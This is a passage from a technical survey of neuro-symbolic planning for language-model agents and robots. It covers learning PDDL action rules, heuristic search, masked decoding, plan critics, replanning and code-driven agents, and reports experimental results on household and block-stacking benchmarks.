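Revision hardly matters in FrozenLake and Maze, where the player only has to move around obstacles. It accounts for nearly all the success in the other four games, which have more kinds of objects and actions. GPT-5 solved about 12% when planning directly from the images, but it is now well out of date.

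These scores depend on prior knowledge, because Hao trained SimVLM on 430,000 simulated action sequences from the same six games. That training required a program that already implemented the rules correctly, and a robot in a new kitchen would not have one. Two 3D robot tasks, where VLMFP solved 92.4% and 80.3% after training on another 100,000 examples of each, also required such a program.

A test with altered rules is therefore more informative, although it covers only SimVLM on FrozenLake. After training on 15 variants of the game, SimVLM predicted outcomes under four unfamiliar rules with 94.2%, 99.0%, 76.1% and 59.2% accuracy. A fifth rule introduced a new kind of effect, a freeze that makes the player lose the next action. SimVLM explained this rule correctly 71.1% of the time but never applied it when predicting outcomes. With such a simulator, the mismatches could lead GenVLM to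 change a domain file that was already correct.

### Inferring rules from recordings

Rules can also come from recordings of an agent at work. A program compares the states before and after each action. Facts that changed are effects, and facts that were true before every successful action are possible preconditions. Some of these will be coincidences. If the robot has only taken warm food out of containers, "not chilled" looks like a requirement for taking food out.

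*Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues) compared four programs of this kind on 20 standard planning domains, with ten recorded runs of each. One program, SAM, keeps every precondition that the recordings haven't ruled out. None of its plans failed, which its design guarantees, but it found no plans in two domains. OffLAM, which assumes that no action requires a fact to be false, solved every test problem in 18 domains, but all of its plans failed in the other two.

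These programs receive recordings that are already in symbols. In *PDDL-ART* (August 2026), Disha Kamale and Dmitry Berenson start instead from a single robot demonstration, made up of images and the recorded positions of the gripper and objects. They give it to a vision-language model with a short task description and a list of action names, and the model has to produce the predicates, the rules and the problem file.

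Before the simulated robot moves, a parser checks the files, a planner looks for a plan, and the model checks the starting facts against the first image and the plan against the task description. The robot then carries out the plan. For each action, the system finds the most similar stretch of the gripper's path in the demonstration, and the model checks whether the preconditions and effects hold in the images from both the simulation and the demonstration. The system sends any failure or disagreement back to the model for correction.

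The planner also detects goals that are already true at the start. An oil change begins and ends with the cap screwed on, so the goal "cap fastened" produces an empty plan. The model has to invent a predicate such as `IsOpenedOnce(cap)`, which records that the robot has opened the cap.

Kamale and Berenson ran ten trials of each of six tasks, four in engine maintenance and two in a kitchen. With GPT-5.5, these were the results:

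| Method | Trials in which the plan matched the demonstrated task |
|---|---|
| Model writes the plan directly, after reasoning | 47 of 60 (78.3%) |
| First PDDL draft | 33 of 60 (55.0%) |
| PDDL with checks before execution | 46 of 60 (76.7%) |
| PDDL with all checks | 56 of 60 (93.3%) |

PDDL outperformed direct planning only once the system compared its rules with what happened during execution. The demonstration also seems to matter. With the older model o3, the text-only method NL2PLAN succeeded in 4 of 60 trials, compared with 48 for PDDL-ART.

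The resulting domain file covers only what that one demonstration needed. The trials repeated the demonstrated task, so they don't test whether the rules would work for a different task, and reuse across tasks is the main reason to have a domain file.

### Revising rules by experiment

Demonstrations rarely include failures, so some learners run their own experiments. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a robot wiping a plate. A clean sponge cleans the plate, a dirty one makes it dirtier, and a can standing on the plate falls off. Simple add and delete lists can't express effects that depend on the situation or that apply to objects the action doesn't name.

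Their system, OHCAM, is given the predicates and the names of the actions. It begins with the simplest hypotheses about each effect, such as "wiping always cleans the plate", and adds conditions one at a time when the observations require them. Each extra condition multiplies a hypothesis's score by α, and each wrong prediction multiplies it by ε, where α and ε are both less than 1.

Suppose α = 0.5 and ε = 0.6. After one exception, "wiping always cleans" scores 0.6, while "wiping cleans if the sponge is clean" scores 0.5. OHCAM keeps the simpler rule, since the exception may have been a camera error. A second exception lowers the simpler rule's score to 0.36, so OHCAM switches to the conditional rule. For its next experiment, the system looks for an action whose predicted outcome differs between plausible hypotheses. Wiping with a dirty sponge would distinguish these two rules, since both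 predict the same result with a clean one.

After 100 actions in each of six simulated domains, OHCAM's rules solved at least 96% of the test problems in five domains and 70% in the sixth. Jewett and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm, with errors in about 5% of observations and actions, and allowed 250 actions for each of two tasks. OHCAM then solved all 15 test problems, while a model without conditional effects solved 20% on one task and 40% on the other. The method requires that the robot can see everything relevant and that its failures are tolerable, which is more reasonable when it handles sponges and cans than when it handles fragile objects such as wine glasses.

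### Rules that correct a neural model

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A PDDL domain file is one kind of world model, and a language model can make the same prediction in words. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model gives each candidate next state i a probability pᵢ. Short Python rules then score each candidate, and a rule usually gives zero if it doesn't apply. The candidate's new score is pᵢ · exp(γEᵢ), where Eᵢ is the weighted sum of its rule scores, and the candidate with the highest new score becomes the prediction.

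Suppose the robot pushes the apple at the closed fridge, and the language model gives "the apple is in the fridge" a probability of 0.7 and "nothing changes" 0.3. A rule about closed doors scores the first candidate −1. The system sets γ to 1 plus the gap between the largest and smallest log-probabilities, here 1 + ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.85. The first candidate's weight drops to 0.7 × e^(−1.85) ≈ 0.11, so the system picks "nothing changes". Because γ grows with the gap, one full penalty of −1 is enough to overturn even a very confident prediction.

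The system also improves its rules and its language model in turn. GPT-5-mini writes rules for groups of similar mistakes by the language model, and the system keeps only those that improve accuracy on a set of development questions. The language model then trains mainly on cases the rules don't cover, and its remaining mistakes lead to new rules.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about a text-based science simulator, an online shop and Minecraft crafting:

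| Environment | Language model | Trained on all the data | Language model in the combination, alone | Rules alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Llama-1B | 64.4% | 61.7% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen-4B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 58.4% | 71.0% |
| WebShop | Llama-1B | 47.5% | 45.9% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen-4B | 47.3% | 46.1% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| PlanCraft | Llama-1B | 80.5% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 87.7% |
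| PlanCraft | Qwen-4B | 90.1% | 85.1% | 77.0% | 88.4% |

The combination beat full training in five of six cases while using 35% to 60% of the training data. In the shop, where pages change in fixed ways, the rules did almost all of the predicting. When Zhao and colleagues used the predictions to advise a shopping agent one step ahead, its average reward over 100 sessions rose from 0.28 to 0.33.

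This arrangement suits environments that nobody could describe completely in PDDL, but it loses the planner's guarantee because the language model still predicts the next state, possibly wrongly, when no rule applies.

### Inventing a missing predicate

Sometimes no rule in the existing vocabulary can explain what happened. Suppose the robot opens the fridge on Monday, and on Tuesday the same action fails because a stool is in the way. Both states contain `robot-at(fridge)` and `closed(fridge)`, so any precondition that allows Monday's attempt also allows Tuesday's.

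*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to decide when to invent a predicate. It starts with a set of robot skills and no predicates. It looks for two attempts at the same skill, one successful and one failed, where the current rules predict that both will succeed or where the effects of both look identical in the current vocabulary. It then shows the pair to GPT-5 and asks for a predicate that tells them apart, such as `blocked(?c)`. GPT-5 labels the earlier images with the new predicate, and the system keeps the predicate only if it helps explain the whole record of attempts, so one misread image is unlikely to add a useless predicate.

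The test was a simulated kitchen with five skills and six objects. It had 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones needing up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones for which the right answer is that no plan exists:

| Source of the predicates | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, who also wrote the rules | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
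| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5, without contrasting pairs | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper, with random experiments | 4% | 0% | 100% |

SkillWrapper came close to the expert on easy problems but not on hard ones. GPT-5 did poorly without the contrasting pairs, so most of the benefit comes from choosing when to ask GPT-5 and what to show it. On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper recognized only 67% of the impossible problems. It also depends on differences that a camera can see, such as a stool in front of the fridge, and a drawer that sticks looks the same as one that doesn't.

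*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the language model for perception. The language model proposes how each action should change a predicate, and a small classifier is then trained on demonstrations to recognize that predicate. If the classifier learns poorly, the proposal was probably wrong, and the language model makes another. Wang and colleagues report success rates two to four times those of methods that only prompt a model, and learning three to four times as fast as methods that use only data.

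Invented predicates don't need names. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns PDDL directly from images, and its predicates are numbered bits, 35 of them for a dinner table. A planner can use `b17` as easily as `blocked`, but a person reading the file can't tell what `b17` means or notice that a precondition is missing. The actions also have no parameters, so a rule learned for one cup doesn't carry over to another.

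### Testing a set of rules

The most obvious test is to compare the learned rules with a reference written by an expert. The comparison has to ignore differences in naming, as *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) does for interchangeable actions and parameters. Even then, similarity to the reference can be misleading. In a domain called Childsnack, Stern and colleagues found that 97% of OffLAM's preconditions were in the reference and that OffLAM had found 86% of the reference's preconditions, but every plan it produced failed because one precondition was missing. Only 63% of SAM's preconditions were in the reference, yet its rules solved every problem because the extra preconditions were true whenever they mattered.

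A test on held-out transitions tries each action in states the learner never saw and compares the real result with the one the rules predict. It has to include actions that should be impossible, or it will miss the faulty `put-in` rule. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses 500 states from each of three problems larger than those in training. It counts the rules as sound if every next state they predict is correct, and as complete if they predict every next state that can occur.

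Perfect scores on held-out states don't guarantee working plans. In the Goldminer domain, OffLAM perfectly predicted which actions were possible and what their effects would be, but all its plans failed. Its rules lacked a deletion that no recorded run had shown, and the test didn't reveal the error because its states came from runs generated in the same way. A planner can reach situations unlike those in the recordings and, as Stern and colleagues point out, can steer towards states where the rules are wrong if the error makes the goal seem easier to reach.

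The tester therefore also has to run a planner with the learned rules and carry out the plans. Stern and colleagues measure both the share of problems solved and the share for which the planner returns a plan that fails. Impossible problems are easy to add, and any plan returned for one reveals a fault. To test `put-in`, a designer can delete the `open` action from the domain file and ask for the apple, already in the robot's hand, to end up inside the closed fridge. The planner will find no plan if the rules are correct, but will return one immediately if the rule is faulty. The test also needs solvable problems. In the SkillWrapper test, the version that experimented at random got every impossible problem right, probably because its rules hardly ever produced a plan.

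## Planning and acting from the symbolic state

The executor can plan when given a state, a goal and a set of rules. It lists the actions whose preconditions hold, computes the state that each would produce, and repeats this from the new states until one of them contains the goal. It uses a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to choose which states to explore first.

### Solving the errand by hand

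At the start of the apple errand, the only possible actions are going to the drawer and going to the fridge. A program could try every sequence of actions in a kitchen this small, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Planning is PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem.

*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011; first published 2001) estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. In this version of the kitchen, the robot is still at the table after it goes to the drawer, and the fridge still counts as closed after the robot opens it. Eight actions are then enough: go to the drawer, open it, take the apple out, put it on the table, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple in, chill. The estimate is therefore 8, but the real plan needs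 12 actions because the robot must also close the fridge, reopen it, take the apple out again and return to the table.

An older planner, HSP, estimates how many actions each fact requires separately and adds up the results. It would count fetching the apple twice, once for the table and once for the fridge, for a total of 14. Hoffmann and Nebel's estimate avoids this double counting, and a program can compute it quickly enough to use on every state it reaches.

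Their planner, FF, moves to a state with a lower estimate whenever it finds one. These are the estimates along the 12-step plan:

| Action | Estimate afterwards | Actions actually left |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 8 | 12 |
| Go to the drawer | 8 | 11 |
| Open the drawer | 7 | 10 |
| Take the apple out | 6 | 9 |
| Go to the fridge | 5 | 8 |
| Open the fridge | 5 | 7 |
| Put the apple in | 5 | 6 |
| Close the fridge | 5 | 5 |
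| Chill | 4 | 4 |
| Open the fridge | 3 | 3 |
| Take the apple out | 2 | 2 |
| Go to the table | 1 | 1 |
| Put the apple down | 0 | 0 |

Both possible first actions leave the estimate at 8, so FF searches two steps ahead. Opening the drawer lowers the estimate to 7, while opening the fridge leaves it at 8, so the robot goes to the drawer. Later the estimate stays at 5 until the robot chills the apple, and FF has to search four steps ahead to find a lower one.

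The plan may also contain a detour. When the robot is at the drawer with the apple in its hand, going to the table and going to the fridge both lower the estimate to 5. If FF chooses the table, it returns a valid plan with 13 actions. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan usually has to search more. Fast Downward, which many of the experiments below use, can run with FF's heuristic or others, as *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes.

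### Spoiling one fact

Suppose the vision-language model leaves out `inside(apple, drawer)`. The robot can pick up the apple only from a container and can put it in one only while holding it, so even the easier problem has no plan. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) points out that the real problem then has no plan either, so the planner can report failure without trying any actions. The failure report is the same whether the apple is missing from the kitchen or only from the list.

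Now suppose all five facts are present, but the name `apple` refers to a tomato in the drawer. The planner returns the usual 12 actions. The robot can carry out each one in turn, and it serves a chilled tomato. The final symbolic state contains both `on(apple, table)` and `chilled(apple)`, so the errand succeeded as far as the planner can check.

### Looking before planning

The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues has a rule for which facts may enter the state. At each step of the exploration phase, a control program lets the vision-language model choose to go somewhere, open or close a container, look around, or stop. The model receives the goal, the current image, the facts established so far and a record of what it has tried. It returns candidate facts inferred from the image and its chosen action.

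A fact about an object's location enters the state only if several viewpoints support it or if the robot confirms it by interacting with the object, for example by briefly picking it up and putting it back. An action's effects enter only after the simulator reports success. A proposal without enough evidence can still influence where the robot looks next. If the model predicts that an apple is in the fridge, the robot can open the fridge first, but the prediction alone can't add `inside(apple, fridge)` to the state.

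The evidence rule helps with guesses and single bad images. It won't catch a tomato that looks like an apple from every angle, and Albinhassan and colleagues say it isn't a general hallucination detector.

Exploration ends when the agent has established the objects and relations the goal requires, when the model chooses to stop, or when the step budget runs out.

### Masking impossible actions

A language model then writes the plan one token at a time. Let L(s) be the set of texts that spell out the actions possible in state s, and let u be the part of the current action that the model has already written. The allowed next tokens are those that keep the text on course to become one of these actions:

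C(s, u) = {v : u·v ∈ Prefix(L(s))}

Here u·v is the text so far followed by token v, and Prefix gives every possible beginning of the texts in L(s). The program changes the model's probabilities p as follows:

p′(v | s, u) ∝ p(v | u) × 1[v ∈ C(s, u)]

The last factor is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and the program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

In the kitchen example, each word is one token. The robot is at the table, and the model gives "open" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, "go" 0.3, and other words 0.1 in total. Both possible actions begin with "go", so "go" gets probability 1. For the second word, the model gives "fridge" 0.5, "table" 0.3 and "drawer" 0.2. The mask removes "table" because the robot is already there, which leaves "fridge" with 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71 and "drawer" with 0.29.

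After each complete action, the program updates the state using the PDDL rules and recomputes the mask. "Open fridge" becomes available once the robot reaches the fridge. An ordinary grammar doesn't track where the robot is, so it would either always allow that phrase or never allow it.

### Searching among the possible plans

A plan can consist entirely of possible actions and still achieve nothing. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the method that does not use images, gives the example of picking up a block and putting it down again when the goal is to stack it on another block. In the kitchen, the robot could walk back and forth between the drawer and the fridge forever.

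The household agent therefore adds Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and gradually concentrates on the ones that score well. At each node n of the search tree, it picks the allowed token v with the highest value of

Q(n, v) + c × p′(v | s, u) × √N(n) / (1 + N(n, v))

Q(n, v) is the value found so far for plans that continue with v. N(n) counts the visits to the node, N(n, v) counts how often the search chose v there, and c sets the weight of exploration.

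Suppose the search has reached the choice between fridge and drawer nine times, picking the fridge eight times and the drawer once. The second term is c × 0.71 × 3/9 ≈ 0.24c for the fridge and c × 0.29 × 3/2 ≈ 0.44c for the drawer. The search will try the drawer next unless plans that begin at the fridge have scored enough higher than those that begin at the drawer to make up the difference. The language model's probabilities matter most early in the search.

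A plan that reaches the goal earns a fixed reward. Any other plan scores −h − λ × length, where h is the estimated distance from its final state to the goal and λ is a small penalty per action. The agent computes h as a weighted combination of standard planning heuristics, including the FF heuristic. Given enough tries, the search will almost certainly find a solution if its tree contains one, but in the experiments it had to stop after 250 seconds.

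### Results and the missing comparison

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the agent in two household simulators. The 200 VirtualHome tasks include putting things in a dishwasher and preparing food. The 134 ALFWorld tasks include cooling an object and then putting it somewhere, much like the apple errand. The models come from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters:

| Agent | VirtualHome tasks solved | ALFWorld tasks solved |
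|---|---|---|
| Two-phase agent, 4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Two-phase agent, 9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Two-phase agent, 27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Model acting directly, 4B | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Model acting directly, 9B | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Model acting directly, 27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |

The direct Qwen models were at a disadvantage because their reasoning mode was off and they could write at most 128 tokens per turn. Gemini 3 Flash, acting directly with a high reasoning setting, averaged 87.2% on VirtualHome and 55.0% on ALFWorld. The 4B two-phase agent's lead over Gemini is statistically significant only on ALFWorld.

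A second experiment gave the 27B model the same symbolic state each time and varied only how it planned:

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Model reasons at length, then writes the plan | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Mask only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Mask and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

On VirtualHome, where successful plans have at most eight actions, either the mask or the search is enough on its own. ALFWorld plans can have up to 30 actions and need both, because the mask doesn't stop the model from choosing possible actions that don't lead to the goal, and search without the mask spends much of its limited time on impossible actions. Masked search also takes less computation, generating up to a third fewer tokens than unmasked search.

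After exploration, the agent has a standard planning problem that an ordinary planner such as Fast Downward could accept. Albinhassan and colleagues don't report how Fast Downward would score on the same states, so their results don't show how much the language model contributes to the planning phase.

Most of the remaining failures came from exploration. Averaged over the three model sizes, the agent failed 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks because it missed an object or recorded it in the wrong place. Small objects, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop, were a common problem. Another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed even though the state was usable, and all of these failures occurred with the 4B model.

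### What the guarantee covers

The mask guarantees that, under the PDDL rules, every action in the plan is possible in the state produced by the actions before it. The proof is by induction. The mask permits only possible actions in the first state, the rules then give the second state, and the same argument applies there. The guarantee extends to the simulator if the rules describe the simulator correctly, each name refers to the right object, the facts the plan depends on are true, and actions have predictable outcomes.

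The plan isn't guaranteed to reach the goal, because the search returns the best valid plan it has found when time runs out. The goal also isn't guaranteed to match what the user asked for. The experiments didn't test how well instructions are translated into goals, because a fixed program derived each goal from the benchmark's own symbolic annotation.

### Avoiding dead ends

A mask that checks only the next action can let a plan reach a dead end. The kitchen rules have no action for picking things up from the table. If the robot puts the warm apple there, which the mask allows, it can never chill the apple.

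*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no mask with a probability. It multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the estimated chance that the rest of the plan will meet all the constraints, including the goal. Putting the warm apple on the table gets a factor of zero. Actions that leave many ways to finish get a higher factor than actions that leave few.

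For a typical task, a single table covering both the output grammar and the world state would have about 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues track the grammar token by token and the world action by action, which cuts the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

Their tests include the comparisons that the household agent's lack. These are the shares of tasks solved with Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, when the system had to write a sequence of actions:

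| Method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3% | 10% |
| Language model with a grammar check | 1.4% | 12% |
| Fast Downward with the benchmark's PDDL rules | 47.2% | 13% |
| Search under the constraints, no language model | 83.8% | 31% |
| Language model, dead ends masked | 81.7% | 33% |
| Language model, simple probability estimate | 90.7% | 36% |
| Language model, trained probability estimate | 90.4% | 34% |

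Executable plans are not necessarily useful. With the grammar check, 97.3% of plans on VirtualHome ran to the end, but most were short and did nothing useful.

The constraints account for most of the improvement. The language model's probability estimate added about seven points to plain search on VirtualHome and three to five on BEHAVIOR, another household benchmark. In a separate BEHAVIOR test that required intermediate goals instead of actions, plain search outperformed the full system, 52% to 36%.

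Fast Downward found a plan for nearly every problem it received. Its scores are low because many of those plans failed when the PDDL rules or goals didn't match the simulator. The constraints built by Yidou-Weng and colleagues contain less information than the full PDDL rules but fit the simulator better. They can be too strict, though, and reject 17% of BEHAVIOR's own reference plans.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also ran the system on a robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of three tabletop tasks. All 60 plans were valid for the robot's estimate of its state. Perception failed in 4 attempts and physical execution in 5, so the robot completed 51. Llama 3 8B without constraints completed 2.

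In *VOLTS*, Massad, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026) also check actions during generation, but they first train a small model in which each token stands for a whole action. With the checks, this model produced valid plans for 76% of 2,000 standard planning problems, compared with 0.13% for a trained model without them.

### Proposing whole plans and rejecting bad ones

Masking requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. The LLM-Modulo design of Kambhampati and colleagues works with any model that returns text, because its critics check the plan only after the model has written all of it.

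For PDDL problems, the main critic can be VAL, a program that checks every step of a plan against the rules. Suppose the model proposes putting the apple in the fridge without opening it. VAL finds that `open(fridge)` is false at the fifth step, and the controlling program sends this error back to the model. The feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every fault or suggest part of a better plan. Other critics, which may be language models, can judge style or a user's preferences, but only the critics that check correctness support the guarantee.

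With feedback from VAL, language models of the time solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of package-transport problems. They solved only about 10% of block-stacking problems when the actions and objects had misleading names, which don't affect an ordinary planner.

GPT-4 solved about a third of block-stacking problems in one attempt. If every attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 1 − (2/3)¹⁵ ≈ 99.8% of the time, well above the 82% reported. The gap suggests that later attempts are far from independent, probably because the model kept failing on the same hard problems.

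Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary planner can use orders of magnitude less computation when it can handle the problem. They think their design is useful for problems that don't fit any one planner's language. In NASA mission planning, for example, several people and programs each check a plan for problems in their own area, and nobody has a complete model of what makes the plan good.

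### Simulating one step at a time

A model can also explore the rules itself, one action at a time. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator with seven operations that a language model can call as tools. The model can load a problem, see the current state, list the possible actions, carry one out, start again, review its history and check a finished plan. The model's choices of what to try replace the planner's search, and the simulator tracks the state.

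They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 block-stacking problems with a limit of three minutes each:

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | None |
| Model writes whole plans and retries | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Model uses the simulator step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |

Göbel and colleagues ran each method once per problem, so a difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. The simulator also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the model stopped early on six problems because it judged them unsolvable. The same model solved four of those six when it wrote whole plans.

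Göbel and colleagues think the feedback explains the small gain. When a programming agent runs a test, the result shows whether the program works. The simulator reports whether an action was possible and whether the state has reached the goal, but not whether the action brought the agent closer to it. In the kitchen, walking to the fridge and walking back to the table both count as successful actions. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding a heuristic estimate to each response, which would give the model the numbers that FF uses. The household agent already has this signal, since its search program scores plans with a heuristic and doesn't rely on the language model to judge progress.

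Block stacking may also make language models look like better planners than they are. On problems that every method solved, the model's plans were often shorter than Fast Downward's, even when Fast Downward spent the remaining time improving its own. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model partly remembers solutions from its training data. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which tests agents against PDDL rules that they can't see, also found little evidence that agent designs or prompting strategies make language models competent planners. Stronger models may plan well without this help.

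### Noticing that the world has changed

All these plans assume that the world will match the symbolic state when the robot acts. The household agent carries out its plan without checking, which is reasonable in a simulator where nothing else moves. In a real kitchen, someone may close a drawer or the gripper may drop the apple.

Execution monitoring compares what the robot observes with what the plan expects. The grounding agent in *ViPlan* did this by checking each action's preconditions and effects. If the initial state wrongly contained `open(drawer)`, the agent would find the drawer closed when it checked the preconditions of `take-out`. It could then correct that fact and make a new plan from the current state, beginning with opening the drawer.

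This check can miss problems further ahead. Suppose the apple has chilled and the robot is about to open the fridge. That action requires only that the robot is at the fridge and that the fridge is closed, so the check would pass even if someone had taken the apple away. A program can find everything the rest of the plan needs by working backwards from the goal:

needᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (needᵢ₊₁ \ add(aᵢ))

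Before action i, the rest of the plan can succeed only if that action's preconditions hold, along with anything the later actions and the goal require that action i doesn't itself provide. Before the robot reopens the fridge, for example, five facts must hold: `robot-at(fridge)`, `closed(fridge)`, `inside(apple, fridge)`, `hand-empty` and `chilled(apple)`. The agent can replan at once if a camera shows the apple on the counter, but if nobody saw the apple leave the closed fridge, the agent won't find out until it opens the door.

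The same list shows which changes the agent can ignore. Once the robot has the apple, no later step depends on the drawer, so it doesn't matter if someone closes it. Other changes break the plan but make the errand easier. If someone opens the fridge before the robot arrives, the step that opens it becomes impossible, and replanning gives a plan with one fewer action.

How often to replan depends mostly on how fast the planner is. A fast planner can run after every action, while an agent with a slow planner can keep the old plan until a fact the plan depends on becomes false. In LLM-Modulo, the remaining steps of the old plan can serve as the first candidate, which the critics then check against the new state.

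Feedback is useful only if the agent changes what it does. The direct models tested by Albinhassan and colleagues received an error message whenever an action failed. On ALFWorld, the 27B model had at least one failed action in 75.4% of tasks and completed only 25.7% of those. In 42.5% of all tasks, it got stuck repeating one action or alternating between two. After a failed action on VirtualHome, the 4B model immediately requested the same action again 74.5% of the time.

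A planner can get stuck repeating a failed plan too. If the drawer jams and no predicate describes jamming, the state after the failed attempt is the same as before, and the planner returns the same plan. A program can prevent this by counting failures and removing an action that has failed several times in the same state. If that leaves no plan, the robot has to look again or ask for help. A misidentified object is harder to detect. The robot that picks up the tomato will confirm `holding(apple)` as long as the vision-language model keeps mistaking the tomato for an apple.

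Replanning also fails when the rules are out of date. If a new fridge has to be switched on before it chills anything, a planner with the old rule for `chill` will keep returning the old plan, even if its state is accurate. Choi, Kim and Woo (2025), in *NeSyPr*, tested agents on sequences of tasks in which both the goal and the effects of actions could change. They trained a small language model on a planner's solutions so that it could work without the planner, and had it adjust its plans according to which earlier ones had succeeded. They report a 62.1% higher success rate than a symbolic planner's on unseen tasks under changing conditions.

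## Programs that call neural models

The apple errand can also run without a planner. An ordinary program then handles the variables, loops and branches, and calls neural functions only to perceive or judge something.

### A ten-line program

Here is the apple errand in pseudocode:

```
def fetch_chilled_apple(places):
    for place in places:
        go_to(place); open(place)
        photo = take_photo()
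        apple = find_apple(photo)                # neural function
        if apple and fit_to_eat(photo, apple):   # neural function
            take_out(apple); chill(apple)
            put_on(apple, table)
            return "done"
    return "no apple found"
```

Each neural function sends the photograph to a vision-language model with a fixed question. `find_apple` returns the apple's position, or `None` if there is no apple, and `fit_to_eat` returns true or false. The other functions are ordinary robot routines. `chill`, for example, puts the apple in the fridge, waits 40 minutes and takes it out again.

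Suppose the list of places is cupboard, drawer, fridge, and the apple is in the drawer:

| Place | `find_apple` returns | `fit_to_eat` returns | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | `None` | Not called | Goes on to the next place |
| Drawer | A position | True | Takes out the apple, chills it, puts it on the table and stops |
| Fridge | Not called | Not called | Never searches it |

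The errand takes three model calls. The program does only what its lines specify, and none of them closes the cupboard, so it stays open. The program also has no action model to check whether the next step is possible.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds calls to neural models into a typed programming language. The programmer declares the type a call should return, and the call returns either a value of that type or nothing. The program therefore needs a branch for when the model produces no usable answer. A wrapper can also store each answer, so the same prompt always gives the same result.

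### Why put the loop in code

*LLM-as-Code* (Junjia Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarize each and write a report. A three-line loop handles this. A model that chooses every step may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. Its errors compound over steps just as perception errors compound over facts. If errors are independent and each step is 99% accurate, an 8-step run is fully correct 92% of the time and a 100-step run 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the 100-step run is correct 90% of the time. The loop's advantage therefore shrinks as models improve, but only the loop guarantees the right number of steps.

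The program also limits how much text the model has to reread. A model that controls the agent usually receives the whole history at every step. In Junjia Qi and colleagues' design, each model call receives only the context of the functions that led to it, plus a short summary of calls that have finished. Input length therefore depends on how deeply the functions are nested, not on how many steps the agent has taken.

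Junjia Qi and colleagues' agent solved 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, in at most 15 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the public leaderboard, the same model scores 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents probably also differ in their tools and prompts, so the loop may not account for the whole gain. Qi and colleagues accept that letting the model control execution may suit tasks with no known structure, such as open-ended research.

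### ViperGPT and Code as Policies

*Code as Policies* (2022) gave a language model a few robot commands with matching code, then had it write code for new commands. The programs it wrote read the output of object detectors and set the parameters of movement routines. If a program called a function that didn't exist, the model wrote that function too.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) did the same for questions about images. Yi's earlier system could use only the operations its designers had written, whereas ViperGPT's programs combined existing vision models with anything in Python, without further training. However, *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) found that ViperGPT's performance depended heavily on prompt examples that people had written for each dataset.

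The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck for robots. Code works with discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on contact, calibration and chance.

### ABCAgent

ViperGPT writes a new program for every question. ABCAgent, which Qi and colleagues presented in October 2026, keeps its programs and reuses them on similar tasks. They developed it at Uniphore, a company that sells AI software to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

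A language model called the designer writes a program for the first task in a family. An executor runs the program from start to finish. If the program crashes or a second model finds a problem with it, the designer revises it.

The program has to list its parameters at the top, separate from the logic. In one family of arithmetic problems, the task is to find the total length of the remoras attached to a whale as a percentage of the whale's length. The program for one problem sets the whale's length to 10 feet, the number of remoras to 8 and the length of each remora to 3 inches. The remaining lines compute 8 × 3 = 24 inches, or 2 feet, which is 20% of 10 feet. For another problem in the family, with an 80-foot whale and 30-inch remoras, ABCAgent changes the two lengths, and the same lines give 25%.

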